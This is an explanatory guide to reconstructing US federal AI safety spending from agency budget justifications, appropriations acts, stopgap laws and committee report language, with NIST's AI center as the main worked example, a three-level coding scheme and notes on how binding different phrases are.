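# Reconstructing AI safety spending from US agency budget justifications and appropriations report language

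## How federal money is requested, granted and recorded

Federal spending on AI safety is the money that US government agencies commit to research, testing and standards meant to keep artificial intelligence systems reliable, secure and under human control. The federal budget has no account by that name, and the money is part of larger sums that Congress grants to agencies with much wider missions. The three most important here are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory within the Department of Commerce; the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research; and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative, long-range work for the Defense Department. Anyone who wants a total has to assemble it from documents that these agencies and Congress produce each year for other purposes.

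Federal budget documents follow an annual cycle. The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2027 began on 1 October 2026. Agencies start planning each budget about 18 months before its fiscal year begins, and payments under it can continue for years after that fiscal year ends.

### From request to payment

Money that NIST wants to spend on testing AI models enters the public record in the President's budget request, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, compiles from agency submissions. The request does not show this money separately because it deals mainly in accounts, the units to which an appropriations act assigns sums. One account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, pays for most of NIST's laboratory work, on subjects ranging from atomic clocks to building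 materials.

AI safety spending may first become visible in an agency's congressional budget justification, which explains the agency's request to Congress with tables below account level and some pages of prose on each program. The prose matters as much as the tables because the name of a line can mislead. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), by Nathan James of the Congressional Research Service, gives two examples from the Commerce Department's FY2027 request. The sums requested for the Economic Development Administration and the Minority Business Development Agency would pay to close both agencies. The department's total also includes $600 million for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which the administration wants to move from the Department of Labor. Commerce's request is 12.4% below its FY2026 appropriation, or about 18%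 below if the bureau is excluded.

Congress then writes its own version. The House and Senate appropriations committees each draft bills, and each bill normally comes with a committee report that explains the sums and directs agencies on particular topics. These directions usually lack the force of law, though agencies have strong reasons to follow them. When the two chambers agree, they pass an appropriations act, accompanied by a joint explanatory statement that settles most of the differences between the two reports. The act may give an account only a single figure and a few conditions, so detail on AI work is far more likely to be in the statement.

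The scale of the FY2027 proposals shows how far the result can depart from the request. For the science agencies in the bill that also funds NIST, a group dominated by NSF and NASA, James reports a request of $22.8 billion, against $33.2 billion enacted for FY2026. A proposed cut this large is good evidence of what an administration wants but poor evidence of what agencies will spend.

After enactment, the agency divides up its money in a spend plan, which it sends to the appropriations committees. It hires staff, signs contracts and awards grants only after that, and the Treasury pays the bills last.

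| Document or record | Who produces it | When | Finest usual detail | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's budget request | OMB | Due the first Monday in February; often later | Accounts, with a short breakdown by activity in the Appendix volume | OMB's website |
| Congressional budget justification | The agency | With the request or some weeks after | Programs, sometimes single projects | Agency or department budget pages; for DARPA, the Defense Department comptroller's |
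| Committee reports | House and Senate appropriations committees, separately | Usually late spring or summer | Programs and named topics | The Library of Congress's legislation website |
| Appropriations act | Congress | Due by 1 October; usually months later | Accounts | Same website |
| Joint explanatory statement | Leaders of the two committees | With the act | Programs and named topics | Congressional Record or a committee print |
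| Spend plan | The agency | Commonly one to two months after the act | Programs | Often unpublished |
| Obligation records | The agency | Through the year | Single grants and contracts | USAspending, the public award database |
| Outlay records | The agency and the Treasury | Monthly | Accounts, and many single awards | USAspending and Treasury statements |

The middle rows of the table have a formal role as well as a practical one. Budget officials divide each account into units, each called a "program, project, or activity". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, defines the term in a glossary reproduced by Budget Counsel (2016), a budget-law website. For accounts with annual appropriations, OMB and the agencies identify these units from the committee reports and the budget justifications. These documents therefore usually determine how an account is divided,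 although the account itself is set by law.

Two kinds of money fall outside this sequence. Congress sometimes grants money years ahead in an unrelated law. By James's count, agencies in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill had $1.391 billion of these advance appropriations for FY2026, from an infrastructure act and a gun-safety act. In some years, Congress passes no ordinary appropriations act. Agencies spent all of FY2025 under a full-year stopgap law without the usual joint explanatory statement, so the spend plans are the nearest substitute for it.

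### Three figures for the same year

Three different totals for one program in one year may all be correct, because they may measure budget authority, obligations and outlays. GAO's *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005), the usual reference for these terms, defines budget authority as authority in federal law to enter into financial commitments that will lead to payments now or later. An appropriation is its most common form. An obligation is the commitment itself, such as a signed grant, a contract or payroll, and an outlay is the payment.

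Congress may grant budget authority for one year, for several years, or with no time limit. Any multi-year or no-year money that an agency has not committed by 30 September becomes carryover, which the agency can use for new obligations in the next year.

The amounts an agency is appropriated, commits and pays out in a year can all differ. Suppose a small testing office enters FY2026 with $3 million of carryover, and Congress appropriates another $10 million that the office can use for two years. The office could commit $13 million but commits only $8 million, with $2 million for staff and $6 million for grants that will run three years. During the year it pays out $5 million, of which $2 million goes to staff, $2 million to the new grants and $1 million to grants it signed in earlier years.

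For FY2026, then, the office has:

- new budget authority of $10 million;
- obligations of $8 million;
- outlays of $5 million.

The office also carries $5 million into FY2027. If Congress then appropriates only $6 million, 40% less than the year before, the office can still obligate $11 million, so its commitments may rise while its appropriation falls. All of these numbers are correct, but a table that adds one office's appropriation to another's outlays means very little.

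In practice, the gap between commitment and payment can be much longer than in this example. The Transportation Department could sign transit construction grants under a 2018 act only through FY2021. The stopgap law for FY2027, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), lets it keep paying those grants through FY2031.

### Authorization is not money

Congress generally authorizes programs and funds them in separate laws. An authorization act sets up or continues a program and often names a sum that Congress may later appropriate for it, but the act itself usually provides none of that money. News coverage of AI policy often confuses authorized sums with appropriated ones, so this is probably the easiest way to get a federal AI safety figure badly wrong.

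The Commerce Department founded NIST's AI center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million a year for the center from FY2027 through FY2029. Even if Congress passed the authorization, the center would still need an appropriations act to provide the money, and appropriators could provide $100 million, $10 million or nothing. *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body* (2026), a trade news page from Tech Jacks Solutions, mistakenly described the authorization as a funded mandate, free of the uncertainty of annual appropriations.

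Later that month the House science committee unanimously approved a separate Obernolte bill that would write the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The draft would authorize $300 million over three years and the bill $120 million over six, but neither sum belongs in a spending total because both are proposed authorizations, not appropriations. The same article reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for FY2026, so the center may receive less than that.

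Congress can also appropriate money for a program it has not authorized. The center received its FY2026 appropriation while the bill to establish it in statute was still in committee, so the lack of an authorization is not a reason to omit a budget line from the reconstruction.

### Stopgap laws

Congress rarely finishes its appropriations acts by 1 October. In the meantime, it passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's funding rate. The resolution that opened FY2027 is fairly typical, and several clauses in its text, printed in the Congressional Record, affect how to read the year's figures.

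Section 101 of the stopgap law continues funding at the FY2026 rate, under the conditions of the FY2026 acts it lists. These include the Commerce, Justice and Science act, which covers NIST and NSF, and the Defense act, which covers DARPA. The rate is annual, but the stopgap lasts only 72 days, from 1 October to 11 December, so a program that had $10 million in FY2026 would have roughly $2 million on a simple daily share. Section 107 charges whatever agencies spend under the stopgap to the full-year act once Congress passes one, so adding the stopgap and full-year amounts together would count the same money twice.

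Section 104 bars agencies from using the money to start or resume any project or activity that had no funding in FY2026. The previous year's stopgap used the same wording with a different date (Congressional Record, 2025). An AI testing program that appears only in the FY2027 request therefore cannot begin on stopgap money. Section 102 sets a stricter rule for the Defense Department. It applies to individual program elements, the numbered units into which the department divides its research budget, and to the subprograms within them, so a new DARPA effort inside an old program element may also have to wait.

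Congress makes exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies. Some lift the bar on new activities for a named purpose, such as letting the Treasury spend on hosting the G7 finance summit or the Navy cover listed cost overruns on ships. Others keep the bar but let an agency spend faster than last year's rate, as the Census Bureau may do to prepare for the 2030 count. None of the exceptions names NIST, NSF or DARPA, so the ordinary rules apply to all three. The quickest guide to the standard clauses is the House Appropriations Committee's *Section by Section Summary Continuing Appropriations Fiscal Year 2027*, but it describes an earlier version that would have expired on 4 December, a week before the enacted version expires. Such summaries are useful for orientation but should not be the source of a date or a sum.

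Stopgaps also slow grants. Under Section 110, agencies may take only the most limited funding action that will keep existing work going. Section 109 also restricts programs that normally hand out most of their money early in the year. According to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026), the delay in practice spreads well beyond those programs, because agencies hold back announcements until they know their full-year funding and then crowd the work into the later months. A low count of AI safety grants in December may therefore be due more to this delay than to an agency's priorities.

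### Where fiscal year 2027 stands

Senate negotiations over full-year funding broke down during the summer, and the House passed a stopgap funding bill by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September (Gringlas, 2026, *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms*, NPR). The President signed it the next day (White House, 2026, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*). It provides funding through 11 December 2026.

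At the end of November both chambers still had work to do on the 12 annual bills. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he had heard no one talk of finishing them and expected another stopgap into February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House had reportedly suggested that it run until 31 March. Senators were also considering an extension of about a week. The main obstacle was that Democrats wanted to limit the use of Pentagon money for the war with Iran, a dispute that had little to do with science budgets. Any deal would need 60 votes in the Senate, and so some Democratic support (Henderson 2026, *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*).

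On 7 December, four days before the deadline, senators were about to release the text of a stopgap, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026). They hoped to combine it with the annual defense policy bill and other legislation, but House Republican leaders wanted to pass a stopgap by itself first.

Another stopgap would most likely carry the FY2026 rates forward, with any new exceptions negotiators add. If funding lapses instead, agencies must suspend nonessential work, though some could continue parts of it using carryover. In either case, NIST, NSF and DARPA would still lack final FY2027 amounts. As of 7 December, the FY2027 figures in budget requests and committee reports were proposals, and the last completed appropriations were for FY2026. The President signed the act that funds NIST and NSF for that year on 23 January 2026,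 nearly four months into the fiscal year.

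## Deciding what to count and finding it in the documents

Anyone reconstructing AI safety spending should write down the counting rule before opening the budget documents. Every inclusion is a judgment, and someone who can already see the sums when making those judgments can reach almost any total. Official categories don't help decide what to count. The White House (2025) asks agencies, in its FY2027 research priorities memo, to classify their funding as basic research, applied research or experimental development, which shows the stage of the work but not its subject.

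Labels are also an unreliable guide. The same memo, from September 2025, calls for research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems and on their robustness against attack. (Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its outputs.) Ten months later, the President's science adviser and the director of OMB issued the FY2028 priorities in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), which used none of those terms and treated AI mainly as a tool for scientific discovery. The change may reflect new priorities or only new wording. The FY2028 budget requests will be better evidence of which it is than the memo.

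### A three-level code

The code sorts passages by how clearly the text ties money to safety work.

- Level 1: the text names AI safety, alignment, interpretability, robustness or the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, and gives a sum for it. Alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended.
- Level 2: the text describes such work but gives no separate sum for it.
- Level 3: the text describes no such work, but a larger line for AI research, testing or standards could contain it.

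The strict count includes only level 1 sums. The broad count adds AI lines that contain level 2 work or are coded as level 3. Passages that fit no level get a 0 and stay in the records so someone with a different rule can recode them.

Level 1 depends on the work described, regardless of the agency's wording. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $11 million to test AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats, and the same passage mentions cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. This work belongs at level 1 because it is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, even though the agency calls it something else.

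A level 2 case comes from two years earlier, when NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* requested a $47.7 million increase for AI, to be shared between the AI Safety Institute and a wider package of research, testing facilities and technical guidance. NIST described the institute's work in some detail but did not say how much of the increase would go to it, so the strict count excludes the whole sum and the broad count includes it.

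An example of level 3 is the National AI Research Resource, an NSF program that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. The House Appropriations Committee proposes at least $30 million for it in its report on the FY2027 bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). Some researchers may use the resource for safety work, but the committee does not mention any.

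Level 3 should cover only lines for studying, testing or setting standards for AI itself, not money for agencies to use AI in their own operations. Otherwise it would include every federal purchase of AI software. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists several requests for agency use of AI that come with reassuring language. The Department of Veterans Affairs requested $4.7 million to pilot and expand AI tools while maintaining frameworks for "safe, effective, and ethical use". The Labor Department requested $8.0 million for a package that includes software licenses, staff training and compliance with risk standards. Some of this money would pay for real precautions, but most of it would pay to put AI into use, so both requests get a 0.

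Smaller sums are often part of larger ones, and each dollar should be counted only once. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the FY2026 explanatory statement as giving "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for its AI center. The center's money must be part of the larger amount, because the two sums add up to $65 million and NIST's own table puts its entire AI line for FY2026 at $56 million.

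A containing line belongs in the broad count only if it is also an AI line. The House committee gives no total for NIST's AI work in FY2027, and the next larger figure is for the $1 billion account that also pays for fire research and forensic science. Including that account would make the broad count useless. If a document has no AI line, the researcher should record the passage, leave the sum blank and look for a figure in the spend plan.

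### Hard cases in the House report

A few pages of the House committee's FY2027 report contain most of the scope problems a coder will face. Most of the passages below include no dollar amount.

One paragraph has the heading "Open Source AI Safety". Open-source models are those that developers release for others to download and modify. The committee tells NIST to publish voluntary guidance and examine the risks of these models, including model integrity, malicious modification, compromised supply chains and data leaks. These are mostly ordinary computer security problems, and nothing in the paragraph concerns dangerous capabilities or a model acting against its developers' intentions. However, malicious modification can include removing a model's safeguards, which is a central worry about open models, so the paragraph qualifies for level 2, with a note that the work is mainly security. This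 classification cannot affect the strict count because the paragraph specifies no dollar amount.

Location checks for AI chips are harder to classify. The committee proposes up to $15 million for NIST's AI center and tells NIST to use part of it for grants on hardware security and on verifying the location of AI chips. One argument for counting these grants is that training the most powerful models takes large numbers of advanced chips, so a government that wants to limit dangerous development has to know where the chips are. But a location check doesn't show how a model behaves, and its most immediate use is enforcing export controls. The same House report sets aside at least $16 million for the Commerce Department's export control bureau to improve its data systems, partly to trace advanced semiconductors, and it would be hard to count the NIST grants while excluding that money.

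Coding the chip grants as 0 is probably better. But the committee gives no separate amount for them, so a coder can't subtract them from the center's $15 million and should note in the record that this figure includes an unknown sum for chip work.

The center's own paragraph is also hard to code. The committee says the money is for AI research, standards development and testing capabilities, which would be level 3 based on that wording alone. But NIST explains in its submission for the same year that the center tests models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Coders should be allowed to use one other official document for the same fiscal year to establish what a named body does, provided they cite it. Under that rule, the center's line moves up to level 1.

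Another paragraph provides up to $6 million for standards on screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Companies make genetic sequences to order, and screening is meant to catch customers who ask for parts of a dangerous pathogen. This could count as AI safety spending because an AI model might help someone design a pathogen, and screening would then keep them from getting the physical material. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included DNA screening for this reason. But the House paragraph does not mention AI, and the threat would exist without AI. The $6 million should get a 0 and go on a separate list of related biosecurity spending.

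Standards for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are close to the line between levels 2 and 3. The committee notes that these systems are increasingly autonomous and encourages NIST to work toward agreed methods of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Level 3 fits better because the committee's paragraph describes no particular safety work. Such standards could well come to include safety requirements, but the committee wants them because their absence is "a barrier to AI adoption".

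### Search terms and what surrounds them

The search should cover the whole list of terms in every document, including terms that its authors seem to have abandoned. NIST's center alone needs several entries. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), an October story about a test of AI risk in chemistry, used the newest abbreviation, CAISSI. Eleven days later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still used the old description.

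| Group | Search terms | False matches to expect |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's center | AI Safety Institute, USAISI, AISI, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, CAISSI | Passages that mention the center but concern other NIST work |
| Older wording | AI safety, trustworthy, responsible, risk management, dangerous capabilities, red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave) | "Safety, Capacity, Maintenance and Major Repairs", NIST's line for its buildings |
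| Newer wording | frontier models, rapid testing, vulnerabilities, national security threats, secure, steerability, controllability | The National Vulnerabilities Database, a catalog of software flaws |
| Technical terms | alignment, interpretability, robustness, testing and evaluation, verification and validation | "In alignment with" an executive order; NASA's wind tunnels, under "Aerosciences Evaluation and Test Capabilities" |
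| Defense wording | assured, trusted, resilient, autonomy | "Trusted and assured microelectronics"; "trusted autonomy" for missile defense |

Searches can miss terms because of line breaks or scanning errors. The House report breaks words at the ends of lines, so a search for "malicious" can miss "mali-cious". It helps to search for the first few letters of a long word as well. Text from scanned pages often has "Al", with a lowercase L, in place of "AI". Federal Budget IQ's quotation from the FY2026 statement contains this error.

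Searching only the headings can also miss AI spending. NIST placed its FY2025 AI increase in a portfolio called Advanced Communications, Networks, and Data Systems, whose description is mostly about 5G and Wi-Fi. The increase has different titles in the summary and the detailed justification.

Each search hit is best read with its whole paragraph and the nearest table, including the table's title, row labels and totals. In NIST's FY2027 submission, for example, a table that breaks spending down into salaries, equipment, grants and so on names artificial intelligence in its heading and ends with a total of $222.9 million for FY2027, but NIST's AI request is $73 million. The larger figure covers a whole program that includes quantum science and biotechnology, and NIST uses the same starting figures in the equivalent tables for those two fields. A reader can catch the discrepancy by comparing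 the total with the program summary a few pages earlier.

That summary can also mislead because it lists appropriations and obligations in adjacent rows. For AI in FY2026, the appropriation is $56 million, while NIST expected obligations of about $70 million. Comparing one year's appropriation with the next year's obligations will show a false change in funding.

### The record sheet

Each passage gets its own row in a spreadsheet. The example below records the $11 million for testing in NIST's FY2027 request.

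| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Issuer, title and version | NIST, FY2027 budget submission |
| Page | The printed page number | NIST-16 |
| Fiscal year | The year the money is for | 2027 |
| Stage | Request, House or Senate report, enacted, spend plan, or spending record | Request |
| Money type | Budget authority, obligation or outlay | Budget authority |
| Sum | The amount, with any "up to" or "no less than" | $11 million |
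| Containing line | The smallest AI line that holds the sum | Artificial Intelligence, $73 million |
| Exact wording | The words that decided the code | "performance capabilities, vulnerabilities, and national security threats" |
| Code | 1, 2, 3 or 0 | 1 |
| Notes | Doubts, overlaps and other documents used | Includes some testing of ordinary performance |

Committees release drafts of their reports, and page numbers and wording can change between versions, so it is better to cite the official version where it exists. For example, the House committee's print of its FY2027 report leaves the report number and the day of the month blank. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) lists it as House Report 119-652, dated 15 May 2026.

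The stage field also helps prevent readers from adding together rival proposals for the same year. NIST's request for FY2027 would give its AI center $27 million in all, and the House committee proposes up to $15 million. Without a column for stage, someone could easily add the two and get $42 million, an amount nobody proposed.

Copying the exact wording takes time, but it lets another person check the code without finding the page again. It also makes later revisions manageable, because if the rule on chip security changes, a search of the column of copied wording will find every affected row.

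### Two errors the code should prevent

The first error is to miss work because its name has changed. A search for "AI safety" in NIST's FY2025 submission finds the $47.7 million increase. The phrase does not appear in the FY2027 pages that justify the AI request, and the word "safety" appears there only once, in a remark about NIST's own work environment. Someone who searched only for "AI safety" would therefore miss the FY2027 request to raise the center's funding from $11 million to $27 million, mainly to test models for threats much like those the earlier submission called dangerous capabilities.

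New wording can also describe new work, so old and new terms are not always equivalent. About $5 million of the FY2027 increase is for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". This work has no clear counterpart in the FY2025 text. Some of the evaluations may cover dangerous capabilities, but that isn't clear from the wording, so level 3 is a safer classification than level 1.

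The opposite error is to count work on making AI more capable because an agency calls it trustworthy. For example, a $20 million program for "trustworthy AI" might aim only to identify objects in satellite images with fewer mistakes. A coder who relies on the word "trustworthy" would wrongly include the $20 million in the strict count. The word "evaluation" can mislead in the same way. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST service that grades how well models perform in selected areas, which may have nothing to do with whether they are dangerous.

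One way to classify a project is by what result would make it a success. It is safety work if success means finding, understanding or reducing harmful or unintended behavior, and capability research if success means a higher score on the intended task. Reliability work falls between the two, since a more accurate medical model is also safer for patients. But if every gain in accuracy counted, nearly all applied AI research would become safety research, so reliability work should count only where the text connects it to harmful failures or to finding the limits of safe use.

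### Two coders

Even careful people will disagree, so two of them should independently search the same documents and code what they find before comparing results. If one gives the other a finished list of passages, the comparison will show where their codes differ but not whether they would have found different passages.

Suppose the two coders classify 50 passages and agree on 40, or 80%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, especially if most passages get a 0. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). If each coder puts 60% of passages at 0, 10% at level 1, and 15% at each of levels 2 and 3, they would agree about 41.5% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.415) ÷ (1 − 0.415), or about 0.66. This figure is rough with so few passages, so the raw counts should appear beside it.

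Kappa also gives every disagreement equal weight, however much money is involved. A dispute over the House paragraph on agent standards doesn't affect the strict count, but a dispute over DNA screening could change it by as much as $6 million. A dispute over whether an entire agency AI line belongs at level 3 could change the broad count by far more. The coders should therefore publish the strict and broad counts each reached independently, with a list of the disputed passages, the sums involved, and the reason for each final code. If the same kind of passage keeps causing disputes, the rule is probably unclear, and the coders should rewrite it and recode every document.

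## Reading what committee language requires

The paragraph of the FY2026 act that gives NIST's main laboratory account $1,249,239,000 does not mention artificial intelligence (Congressional Record, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026). The joint explanatory statement lists the AI figures for that year, which are at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and up to $10 million for its AI center. How confidently a coder can record such a figure depends on which document it appears in as well as its wording.

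### What binds an agency

NIST may not commit more than Congress appropriated to the account, and it may spend the money only on the purposes named in the appropriations act. Within those purposes, it can divide the money as it likes unless another provision of law restricts it. A committee report is not law, so its language alone does not create such a restriction.

GAO explains this rule in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law*, known to federal budget lawyers as the Red Book. A leading example is a decision GAO issued in 1975. Congress had provided $20 million toward a new carrier-based Navy fighter. In the conference report on the bill, lawmakers told the Navy to adapt whichever design the Air Force chose. The Navy picked a different one, and a losing bidder, LTV Aerospace, protested. GAO found that the Navy had broken no appropriations law, because Congress had put the condition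 in the report but not in the act.

The Supreme Court relied on that decision in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had closed a program for disabled children in the Southwest to move its staff to a nationwide effort. The service had paid for the program from its general appropriation, and committees had discussed it in their reports for years, but no appropriations act had named it. The Court held unanimously that judges may not review how an agency divides a lump sum, as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress has set by statute. A lawsuit to make NIST spend $55 million on AI would therefore very probably fail.

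Congress can make a line in an explanatory statement binding by referring to it in the act, as the FY2026 act does several times. The Economic Development Administration must spend its $400 million of program money "for the purposes and in the amounts specified" in a named table of the statement. A similar clause covers about $4.9 billion for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. At NIST, the clause covers only $405,331,366, nearly a third of the account, which goes to a list of individual projects requested by members of Congress. NIST may not use that money for anything else. About $844 million is left for the rest of the laboratory work, including all the AI work in the statement's directives. The project list is also worth searching, because a university AI project listed there would have firmer legal backing than NIST's AI center.

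Section 4 of the act resembles a clause of this kind, but it does not make the explanatory statement law. It gives the whole statement the same effect "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". A conference committee is a temporary panel of members from both chambers that settles the differences between two versions of a bill. Congress now often skips this step and lets the leaders of the appropriations committees negotiate the text, so section 4 gives their statement the standing that a conference committee's statement would have had. GAO did not treat the instruction to the Navy as law, even though it came from a conference committee.

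### Why agencies usually comply

Agencies follow most directives anyway, because the committees that write them also write the next year's bill. In its FY2027 report, the House Appropriations Committee reminds agencies that their freedom to move money depends on "comity", or mutual respect, between Congress and the executive branch. If agencies abuse that freedom, the committee may write the detailed limits into law, and then only another law could change them.

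The threat has some history. The full-year stopgap law for FY2025 required agencies to send Congress spending plans. In its report on the following year's bill, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF had failed to provide substantive plans, so it reduced their authority to transfer money between accounts.

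Rules also govern reprogramming, which means shifting money from one use to another within an account. The Senate Appropriations Committee measures a shift against the purposes given in the bill and its explanatory statement. Where Congress gave no direction, the committee uses the administration's budget request, so NIST's own budget submission can become the standard.

Under section 505 of the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, as the Senate committee described it for FY2026, an agency must write to the committees at least 30 days before it increases an activity's funding by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less, or cuts it by 5%. NIST would have to give notice before adding more than $500,000 to a $55 million AI research line, but it could cut less than $2.75 million from the line without notice. Creating, reorganizing or relocating an office also requires a letter, whatever the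 sum. Section 505 is law once Congress enacts it, so an agency that skips the notice acts illegally even if the sum it moved appeared only in a report.

The FY2026 explanatory statement is stricter. According to Federal Budget IQ, it requires agencies to get the committees' approval before reducing or reprogramming money for any listed program, project or activity. Agencies usually seek that approval, but the requirement is legally weak. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision, and two committees have less claim to that power than a whole chamber.

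The same statement gives agencies 45 days to submit their spend plans. The act was signed on 23 January 2026, so the plans were due on 9 March. A sum in a directive is therefore a good forecast of what an agency will plan to spend, but the plan is better evidence.

### What each phrase is worth

The table ranks common wording in reports and explanatory statements by how well it supports a figure. Most examples come from the House Appropriations Committee's FY2027 report.

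| Wording | Example | What it tells a counter | What to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No less than" a sum | $55 million for NIST's AI research, FY2026 | Congress expects at least this much | The sum, marked as a floor |
| "Shall be for", with a sum | $175 million for NIST's manufacturing extension program, in the FY2026 act | A fixed amount, binding here because it is in the act | The sum |
| "Includes" a sum | $5 million for measurement tools for cultivated and plant-based proteins | A planned amount that the agency can change after notice | The sum, marked as planned |
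| "Up to" a sum | $15 million for NIST's AI center | A maximum, with nothing guaranteed | A ceiling only |
| "Within funds provided" or "within this amount" | Grants for AI chip security | The work shares money already counted elsewhere | No additional sum |
| "Shall", with a task but no sum | A security framework for AI systems | An instruction that NIST must pay for from existing money | No sum |
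| "Encourages" or "urges" | University testbeds for advanced computing | A request that NIST may decline | No sum |
| "Recognizes", "notes" or "supports" | The importance of testing advanced AI | The committee's opinion | No sum |

"Shall" appears twice because the word shows only whether something is an instruction. A coder can enter a figure if the instruction includes a dollar amount. An instruction that gives only a task adds no more to a spending total than a request would, even though "shall" is the strongest verb in the report.

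Committees also mix strong and weak wording in one sentence, so a coder should enter each amount based on the words next to it. The House committee's recommendation "includes up to" $8 million for training emergency workers to use drones, and the committee "provides up to" $15 million for the AI center. Both amounts are ceilings, despite the verbs. Some floors have no dollar figure. NIST's quantum research, for example, is to receive no less than it did in FY2026, so a coder has to find the FY2026 figure before entering anything.

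The same words have much more force in the act. The FY2026 act requires the International Trade Administration to spend "not less than $16,400,000" on enforcing trade rules against China. The draft bill for FY2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), repeats the clause. A single clause like this would guarantee money for NIST's AI center.

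The record sheet needs separate minimum and maximum columns for floors and ceilings. For FY2026, the center's funding has a minimum of zero and a maximum of $10 million in the strict count, and NIST's has a minimum of $55 million in the broad count. Zero is only the formal minimum, since the center has staff to pay, and a figure from the spend plan or obligation records should replace the range once one is available.

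### The $55 million and the $10 million

The FY2026 directive on NIST's AI work has caused confusion about whether the center's $10 million is part of the $55 million or additional to it. It is almost certainly part of it, because NIST's AI line for the year is too small to cover both.

The grammar also suggests that the $10 million is part of a sum already given, not new money. Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000 is to expand" NIST's AI efforts through the center. That would be an odd way to introduce new money, but it fits a clause that divides an existing sum, such as "of which up to $10,000,000 is to expand". The record sheet should cite the full sentence from the House section of the Congressional Record of about 7 January 2026, where the chairman of the House committee had the statement printed.

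One figure is a minimum and the other a maximum, so the remainder is also a minimum. NIST is to spend at least $45 million on AI work outside the center. If the center receives only $6 million, that minimum rises to $49 million.

Some summaries lose these distinctions. In *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on a grant-writing company's website, Cummings (2026) reports that the center itself "just received its largest funding allocation in history: $55 million" and calls this an operating budget. A few paragraphs later, Cummings divides the same money into $10 million for the center and $45 million for NIST's wider AI research. Anyone who copied the first figure would overstate the center's money by at least $45 million, making the strict count for NIST at least five and a half times the correct amount.

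*NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026), a shorter article on the same site, correctly attributes the $55 million to NIST as a whole. But it calls the money an earmark in the appropriations bill, although the act's paragraph on the account has no AI figure. It also calls the center new, though the center dates from 2023. Both articles report the $10 million ceiling as a definite amount, an error that is easy to miss because the number is right.

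### The House text for fiscal year 2027

The House Appropriations Committee raises the ceiling for the center to $15 million in its FY2027 report (House Report 119-652) but also gives NIST more to do. The report has eight passages on NIST's AI work, and only the one on the center includes its own dollar amount.

| Subject | Operative words | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI center | "provides up to" | None | Up to $15 million |
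| Grants on AI chip security and location checks, then voluntary standards | "Within this amount", "directs", "shall" | None | Part of the center's $15 million |
| Voluntary security framework covering the life of an AI system | "shall create" | 180 days after enactment | None named |
| Voluntary guidance on the security of open-source models | "directs", "shall" | 180 days after enactment | None named |
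| AI resources for small businesses | "directs", "shall" | Review at least every two years | None named |
| Guidance for federal agencies that adopt AI | "urges", "encourages" | None | None named |
| Standards for AI agents | "encourages", "supports" | None | None named |
| University testbeds for advanced computing | "encourages" | None | None named |

The change from $10 million to $15 million should not be read as a 50% increase in AI testing, mainly because the new total also covers chip grants. If NIST spent $5 million of it on grants, the center would have at most $10 million for everything else, the same as the FY2026 ceiling. If NIST spent $8 million on grants, the center would have at most $7 million, less than before. The committee lets NIST decide the size of the grant program, so testing could get anywhere from almost nothing to almost $15 million.

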